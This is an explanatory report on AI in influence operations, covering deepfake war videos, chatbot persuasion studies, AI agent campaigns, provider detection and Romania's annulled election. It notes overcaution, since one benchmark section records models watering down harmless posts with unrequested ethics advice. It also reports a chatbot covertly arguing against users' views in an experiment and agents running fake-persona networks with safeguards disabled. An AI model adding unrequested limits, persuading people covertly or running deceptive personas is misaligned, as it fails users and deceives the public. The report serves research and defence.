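The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, describes a case in which Meta's safeguards mostly failed in *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*. On June 15, 2025, a Facebook page posing as a news source posted an AI video of destruction in the Israeli city of Haifa, very similar to one that had started on TikTok. The page had 161,000 followers, and the person who posted the video was in the Philippines. Six users reported the video a total of nine times, and Meta's software put it in the fact-checkers' queue the same day, but nobody reviewed it. It got over 700,000 views.

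Meta could automatically detect AI only in still images, using information that many generators store in the file. For videos, it relied on users to disclose AI or on its policy staff to add a label. After the board asked who ran the page, Meta found that the administrators had broken its rules on false identities and artificial engagement, so it eventually removed the page.

### Would detection have changed the spread?

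Labels probably would not have reduced the view counts much. One BRICS4CLICKS video of a missile attack on Tel Aviv got more than 11 million views with an AI label, though it might have had more without one. On Meta's platforms, a label does not reduce the number of people shown a post, although users who try to share it may get a warning. The embassies' cartoons were also popular with viewers who knew they were artificial. A label may still prevent people from believing a fake, which view counts would not show.

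Videos also tend to lose their AI labels when they are reposted. In January 2026, Iranian state media broadcast a clip of a supposed pro-government crowd with a giant flag, which came from a TikTok post labeled as AI. Thai PBS's *Video claiming Iranian 1,800-rocket attack on Dubai’s Burj Khalifa is AI‑generated* describes a copy of the Burj Khalifa video with 50,000 views on X. Thai PBS's fact-checkers found a correction when they clicked through to the account the copy came from.

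A hidden watermark can survive such copying, so it was more likely to help. If X had checked uploads for SynthID, it could have identified the *Tehran Times* satellite image immediately. A watermark check might also have helped the editors who republished the Evin video, but only if its makers had used a generator that adds watermarks, and a state with advance knowledge of an airstrike can presumably find one that doesn't. Users did ask Grok, X's chatbot, to check videos, but in both wars it often wrongly identified fakes as real.

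For accounts that want money, the payments may matter more than the label. In March 2026 X announced that users who posted AI war videos without disclosing that they were AI-generated would lose their share of revenue for 90 days, or permanently if they did it again, ThePrint reports. Bodnar said in Citizen Digital's *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown* that his feeds were "still flooded" with AI content about the war. He pointed to an AI clip of an Iranian "nuclear-capable" strike that got more views than Bier's announcement. The rule also does not stop an account from earning money on a fake that it labels.

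The fakes also made real footage easier to dismiss. After the June 2025 war, Factnameh described a genuine video of an Israeli strike throwing cars into the air on a Tehran street, which many people online had rejected as AI-generated. Recorded Future reports that in 2026 people made the same accusation about *New York Times* photographs of real pro-government crowds. In *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, Alimardani and Rigot (2026) warn that every side in a war can use this doubt against documented events. Refusing to generate fakes doesn't help a witness prove that a real video is genuine, but a provenance record from the witness's phone could, if it survives the upload.

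## Persuasion experiments and the argument from future capability

So far, most operators have used AI to write more text and have failed to find an audience. Future models may be much better at changing minds, or may run whole campaigns without human staff, and past reach would then be a poor guide to the threat. Detection also takes time to build, because a provider must hire investigators, train classifiers and arrange to share leads with other companies. Some people therefore argue that providers should start early, while operators are still making careless mistakes.

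This worry predates the campaigns of 2026. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, thought AI was already making influence campaigns faster and larger than ever. It also describes leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that seemed to be using AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

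Even if models are persuasive, the case for early detection holds only if operators can get people to listen and if they use models that a provider can monitor.

### How persuasive chatbots are

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test so far, three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. Opinions moved 11.8 points further among participants who talked to a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

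Conversations with two OpenAI models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than 200-word messages written by the same models. Most influence operations publish one-way messages like these, so an operator who could hold conversations might become much more persuasive. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Larger models were only slightly more persuasive, with a gain of about 1.6 points for a tenfold increase in the computing power used in training. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than a point. Instructing it to use facts and evidence worked better, raising the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

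The researchers also improved a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B. It generated at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and a second model selected the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, at least matching the effect of an older version of GPT-4o. But the second model was a version of GPT-4o trained on over 56,000 earlier conversations. An operator who wanted to keep OpenAI from seeing the operation would need a different model to select replies, and the data to train it.

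Lin and colleagues tested similar conversations on voters for a 2025 paper in *Nature*. King's College London's *Weaponising AI* quotes their finding that models were less persuasive when they tried harder to answer objections in advance. That may be because the models did this mostly with people who had already objected. The accuracy of a model's claims did not help predict how persuasive it was.

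In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The best-performing debaters could earn prizes of up to £1,000. The models and the debaters argued by text with British participants.

| Persuader | Shift in opinion compared with a neutral chat |
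|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after training against the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to human message length and speed | About 9.7 points |
| AI without limits | 13.9 points |

The AI's average effect is about two points higher than that of the best model in the 2025 experiments. The difference may be due to the choice of issues rather than to newer models, because the AI argued the same issues as the debaters, who had chosen the ones they thought they could argue best.

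The result for the limited AI matters most for influence operations. Without limits, the AI replied in under a second with an average of 294 words and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to about 55 words and a 92-second delay, it made about 12 claims and was no better than the trained debaters. People on X would soon realize that an account sending 294 words instantly was fake, so a covert operator would need similar limits. The operator could still run many copies of the AI at once, each the equivalent of a champion debater.

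In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. An operator would therefore need to reach people shortly before a vote or keep talking to them.

### When people do not have to listen

Participants in these experiments had agreed to discuss politics for money. In the 2025 experiments, they could stop after two rounds and still collect their fee, but they continued for seven on average. This shows that people will carry on with a political conversation once they are in one, but not that they would start one with a stranger online.

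Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion under conditions closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot, which 3,160 American voters used for everyday tasks for four weeks before the test began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Two other groups used a normal chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

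Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted an estimated 21% of the votes and covert persuasion 1%, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

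The covert chatbot lost effect at two stages. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who received any persuasive message by only 51 percentage points, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Among people who did receive a message because of the experiment, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation:

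0.51 × 0.068 ≈ 0.035

This is close to the measured 0.034. The covert messages may have been weaker because they were brief. In a typical covert conversation, sentences mentioning basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in a typical open one. Users still rated the covert chatbot as more biased than the normal one and were less willing to keep using it.

The propagandist in the experiment was the chatbot's owner, so the results do not directly measure what fake accounts could do. Someone running a fake account on X can look for people who are already arguing about politics, which gives them more openings than a chatbot has. But they face the same choice between occasional short remarks, which do little, and constant argument, which attracts suspicion.

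### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated the cost of getting people to listen. In two experiments with 10,417 Americans, they compared conversations with Claude to videos by human advocates, including real campaign advertisements. The chatbot was about as persuasive as the videos. In one experiment, half the chatbots claimed to be human, which made no difference to how persuasive they were. That result counts against EU DisinfoLab's decision to give operations extra points for undisclosed AI personas.

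In the first experiment, both the chatbot and the video raised support for the advocated policy by about five percentage points a month later. The cost of each additional supporter is:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ effect on that person

For advertisements, Chen and colleagues assumed that only 1% of the experimental effect would remain outside the experiment, because people pay less attention at home. That left an effect of 0.05 percentage points, or one voter persuaded for every 2,000 who see the advertisement. A YouTube advertisement costs about 5 cents per view in an election season, so persuading one voter costs about $100 (2,000 × $0.05).

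To recruit people to talk to the chatbot, they bought advertisements on Meta. The advertisements cost $199.74 and led to 55 conversations, or $3.63 per conversation, plus 5 cents each to run the model. If one conversation in 20 persuades someone, the cost is $74 per persuaded voter. They also tried two other ways to recruit people.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Effect assumed | Cost per persuaded voter |
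|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through the survey site Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper mainly because Chen and colleagues assumed that advertisements keep only 1% of their experimental effect and that the chatbot keeps all of its effect. They acknowledge that this may favor the chatbot. Of the figures suggested by the 12 experts they consulted, 1% was the lowest and the median was 14%. At the median, persuading a voter with advertisements costs only $7. Advertisements are cheaper than all three chatbot options if they keep more than about 2% of their experimental effect.

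The result also depends on how many people talk to the chatbot. Of 8,253 people who saw the offer of $1, 73 wrote at least two messages to it, or fewer than one in 100. Under these assumptions a conversation is 100 times as effective as an advertisement, so the offer and the advertisement persuade about the same share of the people who see them. Better models could make each conversation more persuasive, but they would not by themselves make more people accept the offer.

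Even so, a government could afford these prices. At $74 each, Politology's ten-month budget for the Central African Republic would be enough to persuade about 20,000 American voters if conversations worked as well outside an experiment as inside one, which Velez and colleagues' results make doubtful.

### Campaigns run by AI agents

An operation may influence people without winning individual arguments. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn about groups of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that work together and imitate human social behavior. According to *IO Factory*, which shares some of the same authors, these agents differ from older bots because each keeps a stable identity and writes in its own voice, and they join a discussion at different times while pushing the same story. Readers may then think that many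 unconnected people agree. The single-chatbot experiments did not test this kind of influence.

*Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report, describes early, "crude" campaigns in which agents opened networks of fake accounts, filled them with posts and coordinated their messages. American officials considered these campaigns among the first in which agents built on Chinese models handled every stage. They attributed some to the Chinese and Iranian states and two others to Israeli companies.

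The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans, posted memes against the Republican Party and tagged journalists and politicians. They had nearly 80,000 followers. They were probably part of the network that Meta removed in August 2026. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) says that network had four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts. Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas to Sway US Political Debate* says that about 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. The Instagram accounts therefore averaged at least 2,500 followers each, over ten times as many as the most popular X account OpenAI found in the A2Z network. Some of the followers may have been fake, but the figure suggests that a small automated network can attract an audience.

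A larger network, run by the Israeli company IntelEye, did worse. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) reports that IntelEye's agents commented on posts about Israel's election. Maor Sellek, the company's co-founder, said that it had bought 10,000 accounts but only about 1,000 worked, and that the comments were not very successful at increasing engagement. Sellek called the project defensive research, so IntelEye had reason to play down its effect.

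Automation is spreading, though. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) says that every network it describes used generative AI in some form, and that several were experimenting with automated production and posting. About a year earlier, Meta had judged that its defenses were holding up well against operations that used AI, but it now says that conditions have changed enough to need close attention. Agents can clearly run the routine work of a campaign, but these reports do not establish that a swarm has convinced a real community that its members agree on something.

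### What a simulated audience can show

Researchers can also study swarms in simulations. *IO Factory* creates an artificial social network with up to 100,000 agents. Most are "civilians", who have their own personalities and see only what their feeds or searches show them. Others run an influence campaign through public accounts, and a hidden manager gives them instructions. The campaign passes through ten phases, from studying the audience to evaluating the results.

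When a civilian sees a relevant post, an AI judge assesses it. A fixed rule then decides whether, and by how much, to change a number that represents the civilian's trust in a source or support for a policy. The researchers run the simulation again without the campaign accounts and compare the two:

lift = movement toward the campaign's goal with the campaign − movement without it

As with any synthetic population, the result depends on how persuadable the simulated people are. Suppose the rule adds 0.01 to a civilian's support after each successful exposure, so ten exposures add 0.1. Changing the increment to 0.02 would double the campaign's simulated effect without any new evidence about real people. *IO Factory* accordingly says that its lift does not estimate real-world persuasion.

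The simulation is more useful for questions about exposure. Its records link each change in a civilian's views to a particular post and the account that published it. A researcher could, for instance, remove some of the campaign's accounts in an early phase or a later one and compare how many exposures each removal prevents. The result would depend on how closely the artificial feed resembles a real one, but researchers can check that against platform data more easily than they can compare simulated beliefs with real ones.

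### The case against alarm

Media and misinformation researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay think that people have overestimated AI's influence on elections. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, their 2025 review of the 2024 elections, they argue that the large effects many had predicted did not happen and that traditional sources of influence mattered far more. They also wrote a summary for a general audience, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections*, and in its full title they advise readers to worry more about humans than about AI systems.

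The 2024 elections came before the experiments with newer models and the agent campaigns of 2026, so they can't show what will happen next. In a September 2026 article that Velez and colleagues cite, Simon updated the argument, describing AI as a "worryingly-good persuader" but still advising against panic. The later experiments support both points.

DiResta regards the effect on public opinion as unsettled and is more open to the idea that AI is changing influence operations. The October 2026 article begins with Iranian propagandists who used Claude to write campaign doctrine and plan the Supreme Leader's funeral, an example of what AI can do for an operation's staff.

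Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University raise a different objection to relying on persuasion experiments. They argue that Russian operations now seldom try to change beliefs and mostly try to change what people talk about. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) discusses their new study of Storm-1516, which followed false stories about Zelensky through social media and into Google searches. If they are right, an operation could succeed without persuading anyone, and a more persuasive model would not help it much. Getting a story noticed would matter more, and Storm-1516 already does that with actors, paid articles and influencers.

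### Which future would justify early detection?

The value of building detection early depends on how likely dangerous campaigns are, how much harm they would do, and how much of that harm detection would prevent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI-run campaigns will do $1 billion in damage over the next two years, and that building detection costs $20 million. If half of the damage comes from campaigns on monitored models and providers can prevent half of that, detection prevents a quarter of the total, for an expected benefit of $25 million, slightly more than it costs. If nine tenths of the damage comes from campaigns on open-weight models and providers still prevent half of the rest, detection prevents only 5% of the total, for an expected benefit of $5 million. These figures are invented, but they show that a growing threat does not strengthen the case for model-level detection if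 the growth is where providers can't see it.

Detection would be more useful if the models best at persuasion and at acting as agents remained ones that companies monitor. Velez and colleagues found some sign that a monitored model is more persuasive when they tested the two models behind their chatbot in separate open conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 moved opinions by 0.82 standard deviations, compared with 0.56 for DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model. The margins of error are wide enough that the real gap could be quite small.

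Agents would also make bans more effective. A network whose agents rely on a provider's model at every step stops working when the provider closes the account, whereas an operator who uses ChatGPT to write comments can write them by hand after a ban. The hired persona network that used Claude to decide when to comment or share was already partly dependent on the model in this way.

The evidence from 2026 points toward the less favorable future. The agent campaigns in the *New York Times* report used Chinese open-weight models, mostly with the safeguards turned off. Hackenburg and colleagues' finding about message length suggests that these operators may lose little by using these models, because a persona that has to write like a person cannot use all of a stronger model's advantage.

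Providers might still learn about such campaigns if a campaign's staff use monitored models for other work, such as debugging code, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *Iran's Trolling Caught the U.S. Off Guard* mentions. But the providers could not stop the agents themselves.

Operations may also reach people through chatbots' answers, as Dougan hoped to do. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the Russia-linked video. Its makers did not need an account with either company, so searching for suspicious customers would not have helped. The companies would have had to check the answers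 their own tools gave voters.

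## Comparing enforcement at AI companies, platforms and outlets

Besides a model, an influence operation needs accounts, staff or a hired firm, and often an editor or influencer who passes its message on. Someone can intervene at each of these points, so an extra investigator at an AI company is worth paying for only if that person would prevent more harm there than elsewhere. Detection by AI companies also reduces privacy, because a provider looking for a few operators has to examine the conversations of a great many innocent users.

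### A million false alarms

Suppose a provider has a billion users, and one in 100,000 works for an influence operation. The provider's classifier catches 99% of these operators and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

| Group | Users | Users the classifier flags |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | 10,000 | 9,900 |
| Everyone else | 999,990,000 | About 1,000,000 |

share of flags that are right = 9,900 ÷ (9,900 + 1,000,000) ≈ 1%

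The figures are invented, but any provider with a huge user base has this problem. Innocent users outnumber operators by about 100,000 to one, so even a low error rate flags far more innocent users than operators. If the provider banned everyone it flagged, it would ban about 100 innocent people for each operator. If staff instead spent 15 minutes reviewing each flag, they would need about 250,000 hours, a year's work for some 130 people.

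Catching the last 1% of operators would add only 100 correct flags. Cutting wrong flags by 90% would help more, but still only 9% of flags would be correct.

A second check on whole accounts can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose a model summarizes everything each flagged user has done, as in Anthropic's two-step method, and this review keeps 90% of the operators and clears 99% of the innocent users. That leaves 8,910 operators and about 10,000 innocent people, so almost half the remaining flags are correct. At an hour each, about ten investigators could check them all in a year. The calculation assumes the two checks make different mistakes, but a translator who handles political texts all day might be wrongly flagged by both.

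Outside tips help even more. Suppose a researcher sends the provider a list of fake websites, and the provider finds 1,000 accounts that have produced similar text, ten of which belong to the operation. The original classifier would flag all or nearly all of the ten and about one innocent user, so about 91% of its flags would be right. The same classifier is right more often here because operators make up one in 100 of the accounts it checks instead of one in 100,000. This is a good reason for providers to begin with tips, as they did in many of their published cases.

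A provider can detect an operation by catching just one of its accounts. If an operation has five accounts and the classifier has an independent 50% chance of catching each, it will catch at least one 97% of the time, and investigators can use that account to look for the others. The provider can therefore set a stricter threshold that misses half the operators' accounts but flags far fewer innocent people.

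AI companies also don't have to justify the cost of monitoring by influence operations alone. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes Anthropic's September disclosures, which also covered cyberattacks, surveillance and biological research. A provider that already monitors for those can add another classifier fairly cheaply. Investigators are harder to share across these areas, since a malware expert may know nothing about Kenyan politics.

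### Privacy and political speech

In the example, investigators would still read the conversations of about 10,000 innocent people each year. Many people tell a chatbot things they would never post. A social media company can begin with public posts, so its investigators intrude less, at least until they open private messages.

The harm to an innocent user depends on what the provider does with a flag. An automatic check that leaves no record does little harm, while a wrongful ban can interrupt someone's work. A wrong lead that reaches a government, as some leads do, could do the most damage. Exiles and dissidents often write under false names because they fear their own governments, so a provider looking for people who hide their identity may well flag them. Providers can reduce the risk by sharing web domains and public account names but withholding customers' identities unless the evidence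 is strong.

Some critics object to private companies making these decisions at all. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that AI companies have to make "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. Thickstun was talking about safety in general, but the objection is especially serious for politics. A provider can partly answer it by acting only against deception about who is speaking, whatever the message. But the provider would still choose which campaigns to investigate, and outsiders cannot check whether it investigates campaigns it agrees with as thoroughly as others.

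The House Judiciary Committee's *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech* (2026) says the European Commission has used more than 100 closed-door meetings since 2020 to press social media platforms to change their rules. The Commission has repeatedly said its law targets illegal content and systemic risks while protecting free expression. AI companies could face similar pressure if governments start telling them which political customers to examine.

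### How often models write state propaganda

A provider has less of this monitoring to do if its model refuses to write propaganda. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 17 models from eight providers refuse. The claims it uses come from pattrn.ai, where the researchers work, whose software collects about a million items a week from outlets and officials' accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran. A language model extracts specific claims from these items and scores how harmful each would be if it were false and widely believed. The researchers discard any claim that a fact-check confirms and sample 50 of the higher-scoring ones each week.

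They then ask each model in four ways to write something promoting the claim. One prompt simply requests a social media post, while the most manipulative casts the model as a news influencer or campaigner. No prompt mentions propaganda or the source of the claim. Another model judges the answers, and agreed with human judges 92.3% of the time. An answer counts as compliance if it repeats the claim at full strength or makes it worse, but not if it removes most of what made the claim harmful.

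The same test on 50 harmless political facts, such as Finland and Sweden joining NATO, shows whether a model avoids politics altogether. A third set contains well-documented claims the Chinese government dislikes. The table shows how often some of the models complied.

| Model | State-backed claims | Harmless political claims | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.0% | 70% | 55% |
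| Claude Opus 5 | 13.2% | 70% | 83% |
| Kimi K3 | 25.3% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5% | 95% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.7% | 96% | 41% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.5% | 91% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 66.6% | 96% | 18% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.3% | 97% | 97% |
| Ministral 14B | 90.7% | 96% | 98% |

Haiku had the lowest rate for state-backed claims and Ministral 14B the highest. The three Ministral models, from the French company Mistral, exaggerated the claim in 62% to 67% of their answers. One of them added an accusation about weaponizing deadly pathogens. GPT-5.6 Sol always wrote a post but never exaggerated the claim, and it weakened the claim in 35% of its answers.

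The two Claude models scored 70% on harmless requests, but they refused fewer than 30% of them. Haiku often wrote the post but added unrequested advice about journalistic ethics, which the judge counted as weakening the claim. Users may still have found this advice annoying. The harmless claims, such as one about the Paris Olympics, were also very bland, so they are weak evidence of how models treat heated but legitimate arguments. A stricter comparison would pair political requests with non-political ones of comparable harm, as *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) does.

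The effect of refusals also depends on how common harmless requests are. Haiku complied with about 35 fewer of every 100 state-backed requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, and with 25 fewer of every 100 harmless ones. If harmless political requests outnumber state-backed ones by 1,000 to one, Haiku refuses or waters down about 700 extra harmless posts for each extra piece of propaganda it stops. Most of those 700 users lose very little, but some cautious models score well partly because they are less useful to everyone.

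Refusals that look like caution can also be censorship. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote 96% of the harmless posts requested but only 18% of those critical of China. Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, blocked 55 of 200 China-critical requests before the model could answer.

The benchmark measures whether a model will write certain content, not whether it helps influence operations in general. High Five's short comments praising President Marcos would probably have looked like harmless political posts, and a provider would want its model to write them for an ordinary supporter. A sincere user who believes a false Russian claim, however, may get a refusal. All the prompts were in English, so the test may understate compliance in other languages.

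An operator can also choose a more compliant model. Gemma 4 complied with about four fifths of the state-backed requests, and Llama 4 Maverick with about two thirds. Both are open-weight, so refusals by Claude mostly hinder operators who don't try another model.

### Romania's annulled election

On November 24, 2024, Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right candidate, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with about 23% of the vote. Twelve days later the Constitutional Court annulled the election. Polls had put Georgescu below 1% at the start of November and at 10.6% a few days before the vote, according to SRI (2024), a declassified note from Romania's domestic intelligence service. Georgescu had campaigned almost entirely online, mainly on TikTok, which had nearly 9 million users in a country of 19 million people.

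VIGINUM's *Manipularea algoritmilor și instrumentalizarea influencerilor* (2025) describes how the TikTok campaign worked. Romanian intelligence counted nearly 25,000 accounts supporting Georgescu that became very active two weeks before the vote. Of these, 797 had existed since 2016 but did very little until November 11. Channels on Telegram and Discord, some dating from September 2022, gave supporters finished videos and told them to make small edits, because TikTok doesn't promote copied material. They also told supporters to praise Georgescu under popular posts, including rival candidates' posts. The many comments made Georgescu appear to be trending, so TikTok's software recommended videos about him to people who mainly watched other things.

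Over 100 influencers, with more than 8 million followers in total, took paid jobs through FameUp, a Romanian marketplace for influencer advertising. They urged people to vote and described an ideal candidate without naming one, and the coordinated accounts then filled the comments with Georgescu's name. An account with 20,000 followers earned about 78 euros. VIGINUM thinks the influencers did not know whom they were helping. Romania's Interior Ministry (MAI) found about 130 such accounts, most of which had not marked their videos as paid.

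Other influencers supported Georgescu openly. Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian, sent them at least $381,000 in TikTok gifts in the month before the vote. According to VSquare, prosecutors have since charged Peșchir with 265 counts of voter bribery totaling $879,000.

DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024) puts Georgescu's total at 1.4 billion TikTok views. That is about 155 views per TikTok user in Romania, so the total probably includes many repeat, foreign or artificial views. It is still much larger than any audience that OpenAI or Anthropic has documented for an operation it stopped.

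The annulment would put the campaign in Category Six on the Breakout Scale, but it does not prove that TikTok changed the result. VIGINUM says heavy online exposure is not enough to explain a vote. Rachieru (2026), in *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report on the annulment*, quotes the president's office arguing that the distortion plainly affected the outcome, because Georgescu had been at 3% two weeks earlier. His sudden rise is suspicious, but voters who disliked the established parties might have moved to him for other reasons, and nobody knows how they would have voted without the campaign.

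### What role AI played

VIGINUM's account of the Romanian campaign describes dormant accounts, volunteers with ready-made videos, and influencers reading from a script, and attributes none of the campaign to AI. The following year, however, the prosecutor general, Alex Florența, said AI had generated much of the social media promotion, according to Romania Insider's *Former presidential candidate Călin Georgescu sent to trial* (2025).

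Florența's claim may be right, but it didn't include a figure or the name of a model. *Case involving ex-presidential candidate Călin Georgescu is “most serious in 35 years”* (Marica, 2025) reports that prosecutors counted about 20,000 automated TikTok accounts, which posted more than two million comments, or about 100 per account. An AI model could have written them, but a comment that consists of a candidate's name and a few emoji can be produced without one.

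An AI provider could have found the campaign only if the operators had used its model, and might have missed it even then. The campaign was easier to detect on TikTok, which could see thousands of accounts become active at once and comment on the same candidate, no matter who had written the comments.

### Who was behind the campaign

The evidence about who ran the campaign has changed several times. The declassified notes of December 2024 suggested that a foreign state was involved. Later that month, *Romanian centre-right party's TikTok campaign used for far-right win* (Kroet, 2024) reported that the Romanian outlet Snoop had found that the National Liberal Party, a mainstream party, paid for the FameUp influencers. The party's agency, Kensington, told Spotmedia that someone had changed its hashtag on FameUp without its involvement (*The company that carried out PNL's TikTok campaigns denies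 promoting Călin Georgescu*). Georgescu's supporters then used the new hashtag.

If that is true, Georgescu benefited from a rival party's money. bne IntelliNews' *Romanian liberals orchestrated Georgescu campaign funding, investigation reveals* reports 2.4 million views for the influencers' videos, which is a very small part of the 1.4 billion. In February 2025, VIGINUM still considered the sponsor of the whole campaign unknown.

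In September 2025 Florența said that Russia had orchestrated a large-scale campaign around the election. Romania Insider's *Romania’s cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says* (2025) reports that prosecutors had identified four companies with clear Russian links. But Florența said the 20,000 automated accounts became active one day before the first round, so they could not have caused the earlier rise in the polls. That date also conflicts with the intelligence service's account of a network that started two weeks before the vote, though Florența and the service may have been describing different sets of accounts.

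The House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026) added TikTok's version. According to bne IntelliNews' *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference*, TikTok told Romania and the European Commission that it had neither found nor received evidence of a coordinated network of 25,000 accounts. TikTok has an interest in saying that it missed nothing. But if many of the accounts belonged to real supporters who took instructions on Telegram, as VSquare's reporting suggests, TikTok may have found few fake accounts because there were fewer than the intelligence service believed. According to Dumitrescu's *US House of Representatives*, President Nicușor Dan replied that Russia's interference went well beyond a single platform.

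Romanian officials now separate the annulment from the question of Russian involvement. In November 2026, Dan's office restated the court's three grounds, none of which mentions Russia: the opaque use of algorithms and funding, unlabeled election advertising, and a candidate who declared no spending despite heavy exposure. The office conceded the court's evidence had been incomplete, but said later checks had confirmed it. Dan then said the decision did not rest directly on Russian interference, but that this did not mean there had been no attempts (Popescu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan revine „cu clarificări” după ce a spus că alegerile*). On December 3, he promised that a coming report would detail Georgescu's connections with Russia (Ionescu and Dinu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan*). Georgescu has said volunteers alone made the campaign popular, and denies a separate charge of complicity in an attempted coup.

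Two years later, it is still not publicly settled who directed the campaign. TikTok could act without knowing because its rules forbid paid political content and coordinated deception, whoever is responsible. An AI company can likewise ban a fake network before it knows who the client is.

### What TikTok removed, and when

TikTok removed very little before the vote. In late November, according to EDMO, a European network of researchers and fact-checkers, TikTok dismantled a network of 78 accounts that promoted Georgescu and had 1,781 followers between them. In December and January, after the court annulled the election, TikTok acted against a network of 27,199 fake accounts, which it said mainly promoted the far-right party AUR and promoted Georgescu "to a lesser extent".

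Romania's electoral authority told TikTok on November 20 about election material that lacked the required labels. TikTok said it had blocked this material in Romania, but Romanian intelligence said people could still see it. Better detection would not have helped with content TikTok already knew about.

Recorder, a Romanian news outlet, later tested how easily TikTok's recommendation system could be manipulated. It used a few thousand fake accounts to give one account a million views and thousands of comments, and TikTok soon recommended that account to real users. This is direct evidence that fake engagement can produce real reach. Most cases from AI companies lack such evidence. The test also suggests that TikTok could limit many campaigns at once by discounting new or coordinated comments, without identifying each operator.

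TikTok did better in at least one case before the 2025 rerun. Videos by Victor Ponta, another candidate, had only a few thousand views but nearly 90,000 likes. After his campaign complained, TikTok reportedly removed more than 16,000 fake accounts that followed him, according to EDMO (2025). The tip took almost no effort, but TikTok could have noticed by itself that the videos had far more likes than views. Democracy Reporting International's *323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy* found another 323 suspicious accounts impersonating candidates or parties in the five weeks before the rerun.

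Regulators have been slower. The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok in December 2024, and the investigation was still open more than a year later (Romania Insider, *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections*, 2026). In February 2026 a Commission spokesperson called the company "extremely cooperative" (Reuters, *TikTok extremely cooperative with EU’s probe on Romania election, Commission spokesperson says*, 2026). TikTok also announced a team of 120 experts for Romania's elections. The threat of a fine may have encouraged these changes, but the vote prompted them and they came after it.

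### Accounts, hired firms and editors

An operator can lose much more when a platform removes its accounts than when it loses access to a model. Musser estimates that a banned AI user loses about $7 worth of time. When Meta removed the Iranian network of 35 accounts in August 2026, the operators lost roughly 79,000 followers, some perhaps fake. Building a new following can take months, whereas an operator can find a new model in an afternoon. But STORM-2035 survived a Meta takedown, so platforms have to keep removing accounts, and removals don't stop an operation that has moved to Telegram or a newspaper.

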